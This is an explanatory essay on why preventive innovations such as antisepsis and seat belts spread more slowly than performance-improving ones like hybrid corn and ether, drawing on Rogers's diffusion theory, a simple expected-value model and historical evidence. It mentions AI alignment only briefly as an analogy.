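# Why preventive innovations spread more slowly than performance-improving ones

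## What a preventive innovation is and why it is expected to spread slowly

Diffusion is the spread of a new idea, practice or product through a population over time. Two rural sociologists in Iowa set the pattern for diffusion research in the 1940s, and researchers in public health, marketing, economics and geography then took it up. By the time the communication scholar Everett Rogers reviewed the field in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), it had produced 3,085 publications. His book became the field's standard text.

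Most of the innovations in that literature are performance-improving, meaning that they soon give adopters more of something they already want, such as a heavier crop, a faster machine or a more comfortable house. People adopt a preventive innovation to avoid a possible unwanted event, and if it works, there is no event to observe. Rogers held that preventive innovations have "an especially low rate of adoption". He drew this claim from his theory, without citing a direct comparison of the two kinds. The claim also bears on artificial intelligence, because some alignment methods (techniques meant to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend, or to detect when it does not) mainly reduce the chance of a rare, severe failure.

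### The hybrid corn study

Diffusion research got its model from a performance-improving innovation, hybrid seed corn, which reached Iowa farmers in 1928. In 1941, the sociologists Ryan and Gross asked 259 farmers in two small communities when and how they had adopted it, and published the results in *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943). According to Rogers's summary, 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, 40 percent by 1936, and all but two farmers by 1941. On a cumulative graph, adoption forms an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as fewer non-adopters remain.

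Ryan and Gross judged this extremely rapid compared with other practices that scientists recommended, in a research bulletin on the same two communities, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Even so, the average farmer took about nine years from first hearing of the seed to adopting it. He usually planted it first on a small trial plot, and took another three or four years to put his whole corn acreage under it.

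Those trial plots did much to spread the seed. Rogers puts the gain at about 20 percent more corn per acre, and a farmer who planted a strip of hybrid beside his usual variety could compare the two by harvest, on the same soil and after the same weather. Salesmen were typically the first to tell farmers about the seed, but neighbours persuaded them to adopt it. Rogers thought that this exchange of experiences between farmers was central to the seed's spread, and that nothing could have stopped that spread after about 1935.

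The economist Zvi Griliches argued in 1957 that adoption curves depend mainly on profit in the long run, rather than on sociological factors. Profit explained about 30 percent of the variation in the speed of adoption in his analysis. Rogers called it "ridiculous" to treat economic factors as the sole predictors. He cited his own work with a colleague on the Iowa corn data, which found that profitability and the visibility of results mattered most in combination.

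Both men may have overestimated the early hybrid seed. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, a working paper in economic history, re-examined field trials in which volunteer farmers across twelve Iowa districts planted several varieties in adjacent fields and tended them all alike. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids beat ordinary wind-pollinated corn by 9.3 percent on average, where Griliches had assumed 15 to 20 percent. For a typical farmer that meant less than four extra bushels an acre. Corn sold for 32 cents a bushel in the worst of the Depression, so the extra crop was worth under $1.30 an acre, while the seed cost about $3 an acre.

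Sutch attributes farmers' purchases of hybrid seed partly to promotion. Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and used the department to advocate hybrids. Pioneer's salesmen also gave reluctant farmers free seed for half their acreage, and the company took as payment half of the extra crop that its seed produced. The president of another seed company recalled that during the drought of 1936, hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about double the other corn on the same farm. Field trials confirm that the hybrids' relative lead was largest when yields in general were poor. In 1937 the hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21.2 percentage points. Sutch doesn't claim to know how much of that rise was due to the drought and how much to the government's campaign, which peaked in the same year.

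Pioneer's half-field contract was possible only because buyer and seller could both measure the gain. Hybrid corn was also partly a preventive innovation, since it resisted drought. That protection was unusually easy to see, though, because the drought hit a whole neighbourhood in one summer and the unprotected corn stood in the next field.

### Five attributes that speed or slow adoption

Much diffusion research was about what sort of person adopts early. Rogers also studied what sort of innovation people adopt early, and he settled on five attributes. All five describe how the innovation looks to potential adopters, whatever experts think of it.

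- **Relative advantage** is how much better than the existing practice the innovation seems. Profit counts towards it, and so do status, comfort, saved effort and the immediacy of the reward.
- **Compatibility** is how well the innovation fits adopters' values, past experience and needs. Hybrid corn did rather badly here, since farmers who took pride in selecting their own seed now had to buy it new every year.
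- **Complexity** is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use. More of it means slower adoption, whereas the other four attributes speed adoption up.
- **Trialability** is how far people can try the innovation on a small scale before they commit to it. A farmer can plant one strip.
- **Observability** is how easily others can see the results.

Across the studies that Rogers tabulated, the five attributes accounted for 49 to 87 percent of the variation in how fast innovations spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the respondents were commercial farmers in the United States and most of the studies measured the attributes after people had adopted. Few studies have tested whether the attributes can predict adoption. Support is strongest for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and weaker for trialability and observability.

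The speed at which an innovation spreads is also weak evidence of its merit. US hospitals and clinics had 6 computerised X-ray scanners in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the machines had spread without detailed proof that they were safe and effective. Farmers bought navy-blue steel-and-glass silos for $30,000 to $70,000 against the advice of most agricultural experts. The silos were so tall that anyone on the road could see who owned one.

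### Rogers on prevention

In his 1983 book, Rogers defines preventive innovations as new ideas that an individual adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event in the future. His examples are insurance, car seat belts, soil conservation, inoculation and contraception. He says they spread slowly because the reward is delayed and comes at an unknown time, which makes the advantage hard to demonstrate. He covers this in only a few sentences in the discussion of relative advantage, and adds in a footnote that preventive innovations lack observability.

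The first of these is better supported, because it concerns relative advantage, which nearly every study in Rogers's table links to faster adoption. The second depends on one of the two attributes with the weakest support.

Rogers's examples raise a further difficulty, because a preventive innovation can evidently spread slowly when it is incompatible with people's values or beliefs, which has little to do with its being preventive. Elsewhere in the book, he explains the slow spread of soil conservation by its conflict with the high value that American farmers place on production. He suggests that contraceptives met resistance in developing countries partly because the main methods required people to handle their genitals. The book opens with a failed campaign to get Peruvian villagers to boil their drinking water, a failure he attributes partly to their beliefs about hot and cold. Anyone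 who wants to use such cases as evidence for the general claim must first separate out the effect of incompatibility.

In *The diffusion of innovations perspective*, a chapter in the 1987 book *Taking Care*, Rogers argued that preventive behaviours, such as eating less salt, installing a burglar alarm or buying flood insurance, are particularly difficult to bring about. He also reported that prevention campaigns using strategies from diffusion theory had tended to do better than other campaigns. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002), which looks for ways to speed up the prevention of addiction, describes prevention more explicitly as acting at one time to avoid an unwanted condition later. It attributes the slow spread only "in part" to delayed rewards.

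The 1983 book describes several ways a campaigner could speed up adoption, some of them from programmes for preventive innovations. One is to pay people when they adopt, which gives them the immediate reward that prevention lacks. Rogers concluded from experience with family planning that such incentives do raise the rate of adoption, but he warned that people who adopt for the payment have less reason to continue afterwards.

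Another way to speed adoption is to change who decides. American cities adopted water fluoridation faster when a mayor or city manager decided than when voters did in a referendum. Rogers expected adoption to be fastest, in general, when a few people in authority decide, though he noted that the people who have to carry out such decisions often find ways around them. A new name can also help. People in India associated condoms with venereal disease, so when the government set out to promote them as contraceptives, it tested several terms and chose "Nirodh", from a Sanskrit word for protection. Adoption rose sharply after a huge advertising campaign under the new name, although nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the name and how much to the advertising.

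### Four obstacles

"Late and hard to see" runs together several difficulties that call for different remedies. At least four are worth keeping apart.

**Delay** is the simplest. The adopter spends money or effort now and benefits later. Delay can occur without any of the others. Someone who plants oaks for timber waits decades, but the timber is fairly certain to come and easy to see when it does. Delay slows adoption to the extent that people care less about later benefits than about present ones.

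**Uncertainty about whether the harm would have happened** is separate from delay. Most houses never burn down, so a smoke alarm only reduces a probability of harm that was already small. The same uncertainty exists when protection is immediate, as with a climber whose rope protects her this afternoon but who doesn't fall on most afternoons.

**Invisibility of the non-event** means that when a harm doesn't happen, the adopter usually can't tell afterwards whether the innovation prevented it or it would never have happened anyway. This is different from being uncertain, before adopting, whether the harm will happen. Insurance covers uncertain losses, but the payment is visible when a loss occurs, because insurance compensates for harm rather than preventing it. A climber whose rope catches her also knows what the rope did. A couple who use contraception and avoid pregnancy for several years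 have good grounds to credit the method, because pregnancy would have been likely without it. Invisibility is therefore a matter of degree, and it increases as the harm gets rarer.

**Benefits that fall on others** are a type of externality, the economists' term for a cost or benefit to people other than the one who decides. Inoculation can protect the neighbours as well as the patient, and a farmer who keeps his soil from washing away may also protect the stream below. People who count only their own gain will adopt too few of these measures, even if that gain is immediate, certain and obvious to everyone.

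Better information can correct a mistaken belief about a risk, but it won't make a selfish adopter pay for someone else's safety. The usual tools for that are subsidies, legal liability and compulsion.

### When adoption pays

A single condition can hold all of this. Suppose that the adopter cares only about expected money. Adopting then pays if

d × p × e × s × L > c

Here p is the chance of the harm in a given year, e is the share of such harms that the innovation prevents, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of the loss that the adopter bears, and c is the yearly cost. The discount factor d equals 1 if the benefit is immediate and shrinks the longer the benefit is delayed.

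Suppose a device costs $60 a year and halves an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 of losing $1,000,000 (p = 0.001, e = 0.5). The owner would bear a fifth of the loss (s = 0.2) and other people the rest. With no delay, the device prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 a year, $100 of it the owner's. The table shows the same device under different assumptions.

| Whose view | Value per year | Worth $60? |
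|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, taken together | $500 | Yes |
| An adopter who judges the risk correctly | $100 | Yes |
| An adopter who judges the risk at a third of its size | $33 | No |
| An adopter who judges the risk correctly, but whose protection starts 15 years after payment (discounted at 5% a year) | $48 | No |
| An adopter who judges the risk at a third of its size, but also gets $30 a year of some other benefit at once | $63 | Yes |

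The adopter in the third row turns down something whose value to society is more than eight times its price. A sensible person could make the same choice. At these numbers, anyone who puts the yearly risk below 6 in 10,000 will refuse, and hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 6 in 10,000 and 10 in 10,000. Because the terms multiply, modest errors can together greatly reduce the value an adopter sees. If he discounts the future by half, believes in half the risk and thinks the device is half as effective as it really is, its value to him drops from $100 to $12.50.

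Refusal isn't always a mistake, either. If the owner bore only a tenth of the loss, the device would be worth $50 a year to him even if he understood every fact correctly, and he would be right not to spend the $60. Adoption is low whether owners misjudge the risk or bear too little of the loss, so it is hard to infer from a slow adoption curve alone that people misjudge a risk.

A joint benefit is an immediate gain that comes with a preventive innovation and would justify adopting it even without the prevention. The $30 gain in the last row of the table is enough to change the decision, but it isn't strictly a joint benefit because it doesn't cover the $60 on its own. If the gain were above $60, adopting would be worthwhile whatever the adopter thought of the risk.

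The condition counts only expected money, but people also care about risk. The owner in the example could lose $200,000, which could ruin him, and many people would pay well over $100 a year to halve that risk. Insurance companies make money from this preference. Risk aversion therefore favours preventive innovations and may offset some of the other terms, but only if the adopter already believes the risk is real.

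The formula includes three of the four obstacles directly, with delay in d, the uncertain harm in p, and benefits to others in s. The fourth, the invisibility of the non-event, has no term of its own but acts by leaving the adopter's wrong beliefs about p and e uncorrected.

### Why experience teaches so little

A farmer with a wrong idea of hybrid corn could correct it within a few harvests, but owners of the $60 device would need far longer to learn from experience alone that it cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

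Statisticians have a standard approximation for this. Compare a group that has the device with a group that doesn't. Accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The number of observations needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks without and with the device, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005 the answer is about 47,000 adopter-years in each group. An adopter-year is one adopter observed for one year (in the comparison group, one non-adopter). Over that span one would expect about 47 harms without the device and 23 or 24 with it. A neighbourhood of 100 households with the device and 100 without would need 470 years to collect that much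 evidence, and somebody would have to keep count.

The difficulty arises because the harm is rare. If the device cut a yearly risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, which is also a halving, the same formula would require about 55 observations in each group, which a village could collect in a year.

An individual's lifetime provides no better evidence. If 100 people each keep the device for 40 years, about 96 would never have suffered the harm anyway, about 2 suffer it despite the device, and about 2 are spared, which is 1 adopter in 50. The 2 who are spared have the same experience as the 96, because they have all paid $2,400 over the years and seen nothing happen. Only the 2 whose device failed have an event to tell their neighbours about, so if the evidence neighbours hear favours either side, it counts against the device. This is less of a problem for devices that leave a trace when they work, as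 the climber's rope does.

An insurer or a national statistics office can pool records from 47,000 adopter-years and determine whether a preventive innovation works. But people then receive the answer as a number from an expert, and Rogers found that most individuals judge an innovation much less by scientific research than by what adopters like themselves say about it. Iowa farmers who planted the new corn could tell their neighbours about the harvest, while someone whose house didn't burn down has nothing to report. Preventive innovations therefore get very little of the exchange between adopters and their neighbours that Rogers credited with the steep part of the corn curve.

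## Anaesthesia and antisepsis in nineteenth-century surgery

Surgeons in the early nineteenth century had no good way to relieve the pain of an operation or prevent the infection that often followed. In 1846 a Boston dentist showed that inhaled ether made patients unconscious. In 1867 Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, published a method of preventing infection, called antisepsis, that used carbolic acid to kill germs in and around the wound. Ether improved the operation at once, whereas antisepsis prevented a later complication. Surgeons had to judge both within about twenty years, which makes this a closer comparison than most between performance-improving and preventive innovations.

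### The spread of ether

The dentist William Morton first demonstrated his anaesthetic gas in public at Massachusetts General Hospital on 16 October 1846. He had applied for a patent and would not say what the gas contained, but the surgeon Henry Jacob Bigelow reported on 18 November that it smelled of ether. According to *Slow Ideas*, a *New Yorker* essay by the surgeon Gawande (2013), that seems to have been enough for others to copy it.

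In Paris, Francis Willis Fisher decided to try ether at a dental appointment in early December 1846 (Zimmer 2000, *First use of anaesthetics in France*). A letter about Morton's operation reached the Mersey by steamship on 16 December and an American doctor in London the next day (Pearce 2025, *James Robinson*). Doctors in London and in Dumfries, Scotland, used ether on 19 December. The first uses in Bern, Erlangen and Vienna followed on 23, 24 and 27 January 1847 (Schwarz 1991, *The development of anesthesia in german-speaking regions in the 19th century*), and those in Stockholm and Copenhagen around 6 and 20 February (Secher 1985, *The introduction of ether anaesthesia in the Nordic countries*). The first recorded anaesthetic in Australia came in June, and the Australian Society of Anaesthetists' *History and heritage* attributes the delay to the speed of ships.

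Ether met more resistance in America than these dates of first use suggest. *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary* dates the first recorded operation under ether to 13 February 1847 in New York and 19 July in Philadelphia, months after Bern and Vienna. In 1852 a doctor told the *Philadelphia County Medical Society* that most of the city's doctors still distrusted anaesthetics as a dangerous innovation. Gawande says that virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia within seven years, so Philadelphia must have accepted it near the end of that period.

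### The spread of antisepsis

Lister's first papers, published in *The Lancet* in the spring of 1867, described eleven compound fractures (broken bones with a wound through the skin), nine of which healed. Over the next two years, thirteen surgeons at ten large London hospitals published their experience of carbolic acid. *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* (Tröhler, 2014) reports that some were enthusiastic and others had given it up as useless. In Leeds, the senior surgeon Thomas Nunneley announced that his colleagues had tried the method and abandoned it. According to *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* (Worboys, 2013), one of those colleagues then wrote to tell Lister that they had as much confidence in it as ever.

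London surgeons resisted antisepsis longest in Britain. An anonymous doctor spent seven years from the early 1870s at one of the city's largest hospitals. In *Lord Lister* (1918), a series of articles, he recalled that no surgical lecture there ever mentioned antiseptics. He was a partisan of Lister writing some forty years later, but Tröhler also finds that leading London surgeons were waiting for clear proof in 1879.

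German-speaking countries adopted antisepsis much more quickly. *Farmer to industrialist*, a history of antisepsis in German surgery, describes its acceptance there as "rapid and emphatic". In France, Just Lucas-Championnière visited Lister in 1868 and published the first authoritative book on antiseptic surgery in 1876. *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* credits him with introducing the method to France.

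Lister toured the United States for two months in 1876 to win over its doctors, a trip that *Joseph Lister and his 1876 tour of America* (2013) describes. He had limited success. In *Listerism and Another Step in Advance* (1885), an army surgeon named Girard complained that Lister still had adversaries. A man who trained at about that time at Massachusetts General Hospital, where Morton had demonstrated ether, remembered hand washing as perfunctory. Surgeons there soaked their instruments in carbolic acid but operated in coats stiff with old blood.

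The adoption of antisepsis is hard to date because surgeons took some of Lister's practices and left others, an approach Worboys describes as "pick and mix". Gawande estimates that Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine, which is probably about right for Britain and America but too long for Germany.

### What each asked of the surgeon

Ether was difficult to use. Surgeons had to obtain it, build an inhaler and keep adjusting the device to get the dose right. Many switched to chloroform, which was stronger and could kill if they misjudged the dose. But an anaesthetised patient lay still and silent, so the surgeon no longer had to rush, and he knew within minutes whether the drug had worked.

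Antisepsis took more work and kept the surgeon busy for weeks. He had to soak his hands, instruments and sutures in carbolic acid, and for a time Lister also sprayed a mist of it over the patient. To open an abscess, the surgeon laid a rag soaked in carbolic acid and linseed oil over the skin, cut underneath it, and let the rag fall back over the opening. He then covered the opening with carbolic putty spread on a sheet of tin. One of Lister's patients needed fresh putty regularly for four months. Even dilute acid burned surgeons' hands. If all went well, antisepsis prevented infection, but it didn't make the operation any easier.

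### Lister's figures

Lister published no comparative statistics until 1870. He then reported that 16 of his 35 amputation patients died before he adopted antisepsis and 6 of 40 died afterwards, a fall from 46 to 15 percent. He conceded that the numbers were too small for a satisfactory comparison.

The fall in the death rate was large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If antisepsis had made no difference, a gap this wide would occur less than 1 percent of the time, according to a chi-square test. The medical researcher J. P. Bull made much the same point in 1959. The size of the benefit was far less certain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from about 11 to 51 percentage points. Because infection killed so many patients, the sample-size formula gives only about 31 patients in each group here, compared with 47,000 adopter-years for a device that halves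 a risk of 1 in 1,000.

A surgeon who tried the method only a few times would have learned much less. If he used it in three amputations and it worked as well for him as for Lister, he would still have had a 39 percent chance of losing at least one patient. Without antisepsis, at Lister's earlier death rate, he would have had a 16 percent chance of losing none. One patient was enough to test ether, because nobody had slept through an amputation before.

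The harder problem was that Lister compared different years, and much else could have changed between them. Tröhler compares Lister's results for arm amputations with death rates that the historian Hamilton later calculated for the whole Glasgow Royal Infirmary. The counts below for Lister's wards are calculated from his percentages.

| Year | Death rate, whole infirmary | Deaths, Lister's wards |
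|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 25% | 4 of 7 |
| 1865 | 9% | No data |
| 1866 | 35% | 3 of 5 |
| 1867 | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| 1868 | 59% | 0 of 3 |
| 1869 | 34% | 1 of 6 |

Lister's wards had been worse than the infirmary as a whole, so part of the improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad spell. Hospital epidemics came and went, and the infirmary's rate for these operations had swung between 12 and 50 percent from 1861 to 1864. Lister gave no figures for 1865, the infirmary's best year, saying that the records were imperfect. Tröhler suspects this was a pretext and thinks the wider record makes Lister's case much less convincing.

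Part of that record seems to support Lister, though. The infirmary's death rate was higher from 1867 to 1869 than in the previous three years, while he lost 1 patient in 12, so a general lull in infection can't explain his results. But nobody knows how many operations the infirmary's percentages are based on or whether its patients were as badly injured as his. A careful reader in 1870 could have been fairly sure that something in Lister's wards was saving lives, but not that it was the carbolic acid rather than cleaner wards, better operating or the choice of patients.

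A trial could have settled this. *The Lancet* repeatedly suggested that a teaching hospital set one ward aside for antisepsis and compare it with the others, but apparently no hospital did. When the London surgeon William Savory asked for comparative figures in 1879, Lister declined and continued to rely on case histories.

### Gawande's explanation

Gawande first dismisses three explanations for why antisepsis spread more slowly than anaesthesia. He doesn't think money explains it, because a lower death rate should attract patients as painless surgery did, and living patients are more likely to pay. He also doesn't think antisepsis was too strange, since the idea of a gas that suspends consciousness was just as odd, or too complex, since surgeons created a new medical specialty to handle the difficulties of anaesthesia.

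He is left with two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, whereas germs were invisible and their effects appeared well after the operation. Both innovations helped patients, but only anaesthesia made life better for surgeons.

The problem that antisepsis addressed was only partly invisible. Surgeons could see and smell infected wounds, but they couldn't see the germs, and many thought pus was a necessary part of healing. Infections appeared within days or weeks of an operation, a short delay by the standards of prevention, and they were common, killing up to half of patients after major operations. Delay and rarity therefore can't be the main reasons antisepsis took a generation to spread.

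That makes the difference in who benefited more important. The surgeon decided whether to use antiseptics and burned his hands with them, but most of the benefit went to the patient, whose life they could save. The financial motive that Gawande raises would reduce this problem if patients could choose surgeons by their death rates, but most patients could not have known those rates. Tröhler records a remark that as late as 1890 people were only "beginning" to doubt hospitals that didn't publish their results.

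Legal Evolution, a blog about innovation in the legal profession, has tried to quantify the comparison by scoring anaesthesia and antisepsis on Rogers's five attributes. The scores run from −3 for an attribute that strongly slowed adoption to +3 for one that strongly sped it up. The blog scores relative advantage separately for patients and doctors.

| Attribute | Ether | Antisepsis |
|---|---|---|
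| Relative advantage for patients | +3 | +3 |
| Relative advantage for doctors | +3 | −3 |
| Compatibility | −2 | −3 |
| Complexity | −2 | −3 |
| Trialability | +1 | −3 |
| Observability | +3 | −3 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **−12** |

The scores are a convenient summary of Gawande's essay, but they aren't separate evidence for it, because the blog's history comes from him and the scores were assigned when it was already known which innovation had spread faster. The blog acknowledges that such scales are partly subjective. It also counts the trouble of changing gowns and gloves after each procedure against antisepsis, though surgeons adopted that practice only later.

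The scores also don't explain why surgeons adopted Lister's method faster in Germany than in Britain. The method was as complicated in Halle as in London, and a total of −12 should have meant slow adoption in both. Rogers's attributes describe how an innovation looks to potential adopters, and the method may well have looked better to Germans. But to establish that, somebody would have had to ask German and British surgeons what they thought of it before they adopted it.

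### Other reasons for resistance

Surgeons had no comparable alternative to ether for preventing pain, but those who refused carbolic acid often had another way of preventing infection. Some used zinc chloride dressings. Rudolf Krönlein in Zürich exposed wounds to fresh air and claimed comparable results. Lawson Tait, a surgeon in Birmingham, relied on strict cleanliness and cold water. In 1882 he reported 3 deaths in 100 operations to remove ovarian growths, done without any of Lister's procedures.

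Tait's figures have the same weakness as Lister's, since he compared his own patients with other people's. But they do show that surgeons took up prevention faster than the slow adoption of antisepsis suggests. Part of the delay came from a dispute about which preventive method to use, and later surgery also drew partly on the cleanliness school.

Carbolic acid also did harm. Lister himself noticed that it irritated wounds and made them weep. In 1868 Tait reported twelve compound fractures that had seemed likely to heal without pus. Only the two he had treated with Lister's acid paste produced any. Two cases prove very little, but they probably influenced Tait more than a table of results from Glasgow.

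Lister kept changing his method. His 1867 address, *Antiseptic Principle Of The Practice Of Surgery, 1867*, already describes an improvement from "the past few weeks" on a dressing he had published that spring. MDDUS's *Celebrating a surgical legacy* notes that he had renounced the carbolic spray by 1890. Critics took the changes as an admission that earlier versions had been defective. Lister's supporters saw steady progress, and Worboys agrees with them. Either way, a surgeon who had tested one version could not be sure whether his results would hold for the next.

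Poor imitation made this worse. According to an earlier article in the *Lord Lister* series, most of the London surgeons who tried antisepsis had not trained with Lister. They neglected the dressings, their patients did badly, and onlookers blamed the method. This may be true, but a supporter can explain away any failure by saying that the surgeon hadn't followed the rules.

The dispute over germ theory probably slowed the adoption of antisepsis less than one might expect. Eminent doctors still denied in 1888 that germs caused wound disease, as Gaston told medical students in Atlanta in *Aseptic, Antiseptic and Septic Surgery*. But surgeons could use carbolic acid without believing in germs, and many did. In a footnote to the published version of an 1875 lecture, Lister wrote that someone who blamed a self-multiplying chemical ferment instead should treat wounds in exactly the same way. Disbelief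 did more harm to how thoroughly surgeons followed the method, because a surgeon who thought of carbolic acid as just another wound dressing had little reason to soak his sutures in it.

### Was the caution sensible?

*The spread of medical innovations*, a Cognition and Culture blog post responding to Gawande, suggests that doctors may have good reason to adopt new treatments slowly. It cites a review of ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among those that tested an established standard of care, more found against the practice than confirmed it. If modern treatments, supposedly based on scientific evidence, fail that often, waiting before adopting a new one may benefit patients.

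Researchers have more reason to test doubtful practices, so the review doesn't show that most medical practices are useless. But the argument fits the 1860s fairly well. Surgeons had seen hundreds of wound treatments adopted and abandoned, and some had already tried carbolic acid. Lister's evidence in 1867 was eleven cases he had chosen to publish. It was reasonable for surgeons to wait for more, and those who refused to use his carbolic spray turned out to be right about it.

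Surgeons accepted ether within weeks, on even less evidence of safety, so caution doesn't explain why they were slower to adopt antisepsis. A cautious doctor should worry about an anaesthetic that occasionally kills a healthy patient. But surgeons saw the benefit of anaesthesia in every case and deaths in only a few, so experience favoured adoption. With antisepsis, they saw the drawbacks at every operation but could see the benefit only by comparing outcomes with and without it.

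Waiting twelve years for proof that nobody tried to produce is also hard to defend. In 1890, Tait proposed planned experiments with well-defined groups. He reported the objection that they would hamper surgeons' liberty of action, and replied that the existing liberty was "licence".

### How prevention won

German surgeons adopted antisepsis before laboratory research had proved much about wounds. *Professor Richard Von Volkmann*, an 1890 obituary, names Volkmann, who ran the surgical clinic at Halle, as the first to practise it in Germany. Tröhler suggests that German and Swiss surgeons accepted ideas from laboratory science more easily than the British did. Because some early users worked in leading university clinics, younger surgeons could learn the method by watching it done properly.

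The proof came soon afterwards. In 1878 the German bacteriologist Robert Koch published experiments in which he injected putrid fluids into mice, produced six wound diseases and linked them to recognisable bacteria. Alexander Ogston, a surgeon in Aberdeen, described staphylococci in pus from an abscess in 1880, according to King's College London. Ernst von Bergmann, who took over Berlin's university surgical clinic in 1882, hired assistants trained in bacteriology. One of them, Friedrich Fehleisen, grew the bacteria of erysipelas, a common wound disease, in pure culture. Doctors then believed that erysipelas helped to cure cancer, so he inoculated cancer patients with the bacteria, and the patients developed erysipelas.

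Laboratory methods also gave surgeons a much quicker way to judge prevention. Instead of waiting to see how many patients died, they could take a sample from an instrument or a hand and see whether bacteria grew. At a meeting of the German Society for Surgery in 1886, the Hamburg surgeon Hermann Kümmell showed cultures from hands disinfected with carbolic acid and with corrosive sublimate, a mercury compound. Both were full of bacteria, so his colleagues could see that the disinfection had failed.

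These tests weren't infallible. In 1881 Koch found that carbolic acid was almost useless for killing germs and that corrosive sublimate was far better, and many surgeons, including Lister, switched. *Carbolic Acid in Surgery* reported that by 1893 Lister had gone back to carbolic acid, arguing that Koch had exaggerated the sublimate's power.

By then surgery was moving to asepsis, which keeps germs out of the wound instead of killing them there. Surgeons boiled or steamed their instruments and dressings, and later wore sterile gowns and gloves. Bergmann's assistant Kurt Schimmelbusch described the system in an 1892 guide, which had appeared in almost every European language by 1895. Asepsis required at least as much discipline as Lister's method, but surgeons no longer had to work in a carbolic mist.

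Prevention had also begun to benefit surgeons themselves. The speaker in *Looking Back* (1933) remembered an early debate at which most surgeons seemed to oppose Lister. One supporter, John Wood, said he had performed 137 hernia operations by Lister's methods in a year, without a death or any pus, and that many of the patients had come from America. The figures are a recollection of what Wood claimed, but they suggest why an ambitious surgeon might accept the extra trouble of Lister's methods. In 1877 Lister wired together a broken kneecap, and *Farmer to industrialist* treats control of infection as crucial to the expansion of surgery that followed. A surgeon who wanted to do such operations now needed antisepsis or asepsis, whatever he thought of the death rate from amputations.

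## Seat belts, airbags and crash ratings in American cars

Rogers used the seat belt as one of his examples of a preventive innovation. Unlike carbolic acid, which surgeons used to protect their patients, a seat belt mainly protects the person who uses it, and it does so as soon as it is buckled. Delayed benefits and benefits that go to other people were therefore only minor obstacles to its adoption, yet most Americans went without belts for decades.

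The larger obstacles were that serious crashes were rare and seat belts were a bother. About 38,000 people died on American roads in 1954. Someone who rode in a car twice a day faced very roughly a one in three million chance of dying on each trip, and would have had to fasten the belt every time.

### Belts as an option

The aircraft industry developed the seat belt, and by the mid-1930s some doctors, pilots and engineers wanted it in cars. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that the carmaker Nash installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. George Romney, who later ran the company, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out.

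Some resistance to seat belts came from mistaken beliefs. Many motorists thought they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Cornell University researchers reported in 1954 that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, based on injuries that police and doctors recorded from every wreck in the sample areas. Other motorists feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, but fire followed only 0.2 percent of accidents that caused injuries, and submersion 0.3 percent.

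Other complaints were justified. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belts in 1956, all of them stained fabric to some degree, and two-thirds failed minimum performance standards, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Buyers couldn't tell a good belt from a bad one by looking.

General Motors, the largest carmaker, opposed seat belts, saying they might cause injuries. In 1955 an industry committee chaired by GM's safety engineer concluded that it would be unethical to recommend belts until more was known. The committee's evidence included an experiment at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped it. Ford had better evidence from comparing 81 cars that had belts with 81 similar cars that didn't, matched for factors including the type and speed of the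 crash. It found about 60 percent fewer injuries with belts. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

GM also had a commercial objection: talk of crashes made driving seem less fun, and the company worried that it would put people off cars altogether. Anyone selling prevention faces this problem, because they have to bring up the harm they want to prevent, while someone selling a better seed can talk about the harvest.

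### The saying that safety does not sell

Ford tried to sell safety with its 1956 models, introduced in September 1955. They came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to collapse slowly on impact and a rear-view mirror with a backing to hold broken glass. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to advertise safety. Within a month, almost 60 percent of car owners in a national survey understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford.

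Chevrolet, GM's main brand, advertised power and styling, and by the end of December 1955 it was pulling ahead of Ford. In January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety. Many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note from The Henry Ford museum in Michigan.

The sales figures don't support the idea that safety drove buyers away. Ronan shows that Ford's share of new-car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. The whole industry had a poor year. Chevrolet had also restyled its cars substantially, while Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might have done worse without the campaign. Some Ford officials believed that safety had sold about 200,000 extra cars. But *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an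 article on the car enthusiasts' site Mac's Motor City Garage, says that most buyers "just tuned out".

Sales of optional features are a more direct test because buyers had to choose them. After the 1956 season, Ford published the share of its customers who ordered each of several features in its first year on offer.

| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
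| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

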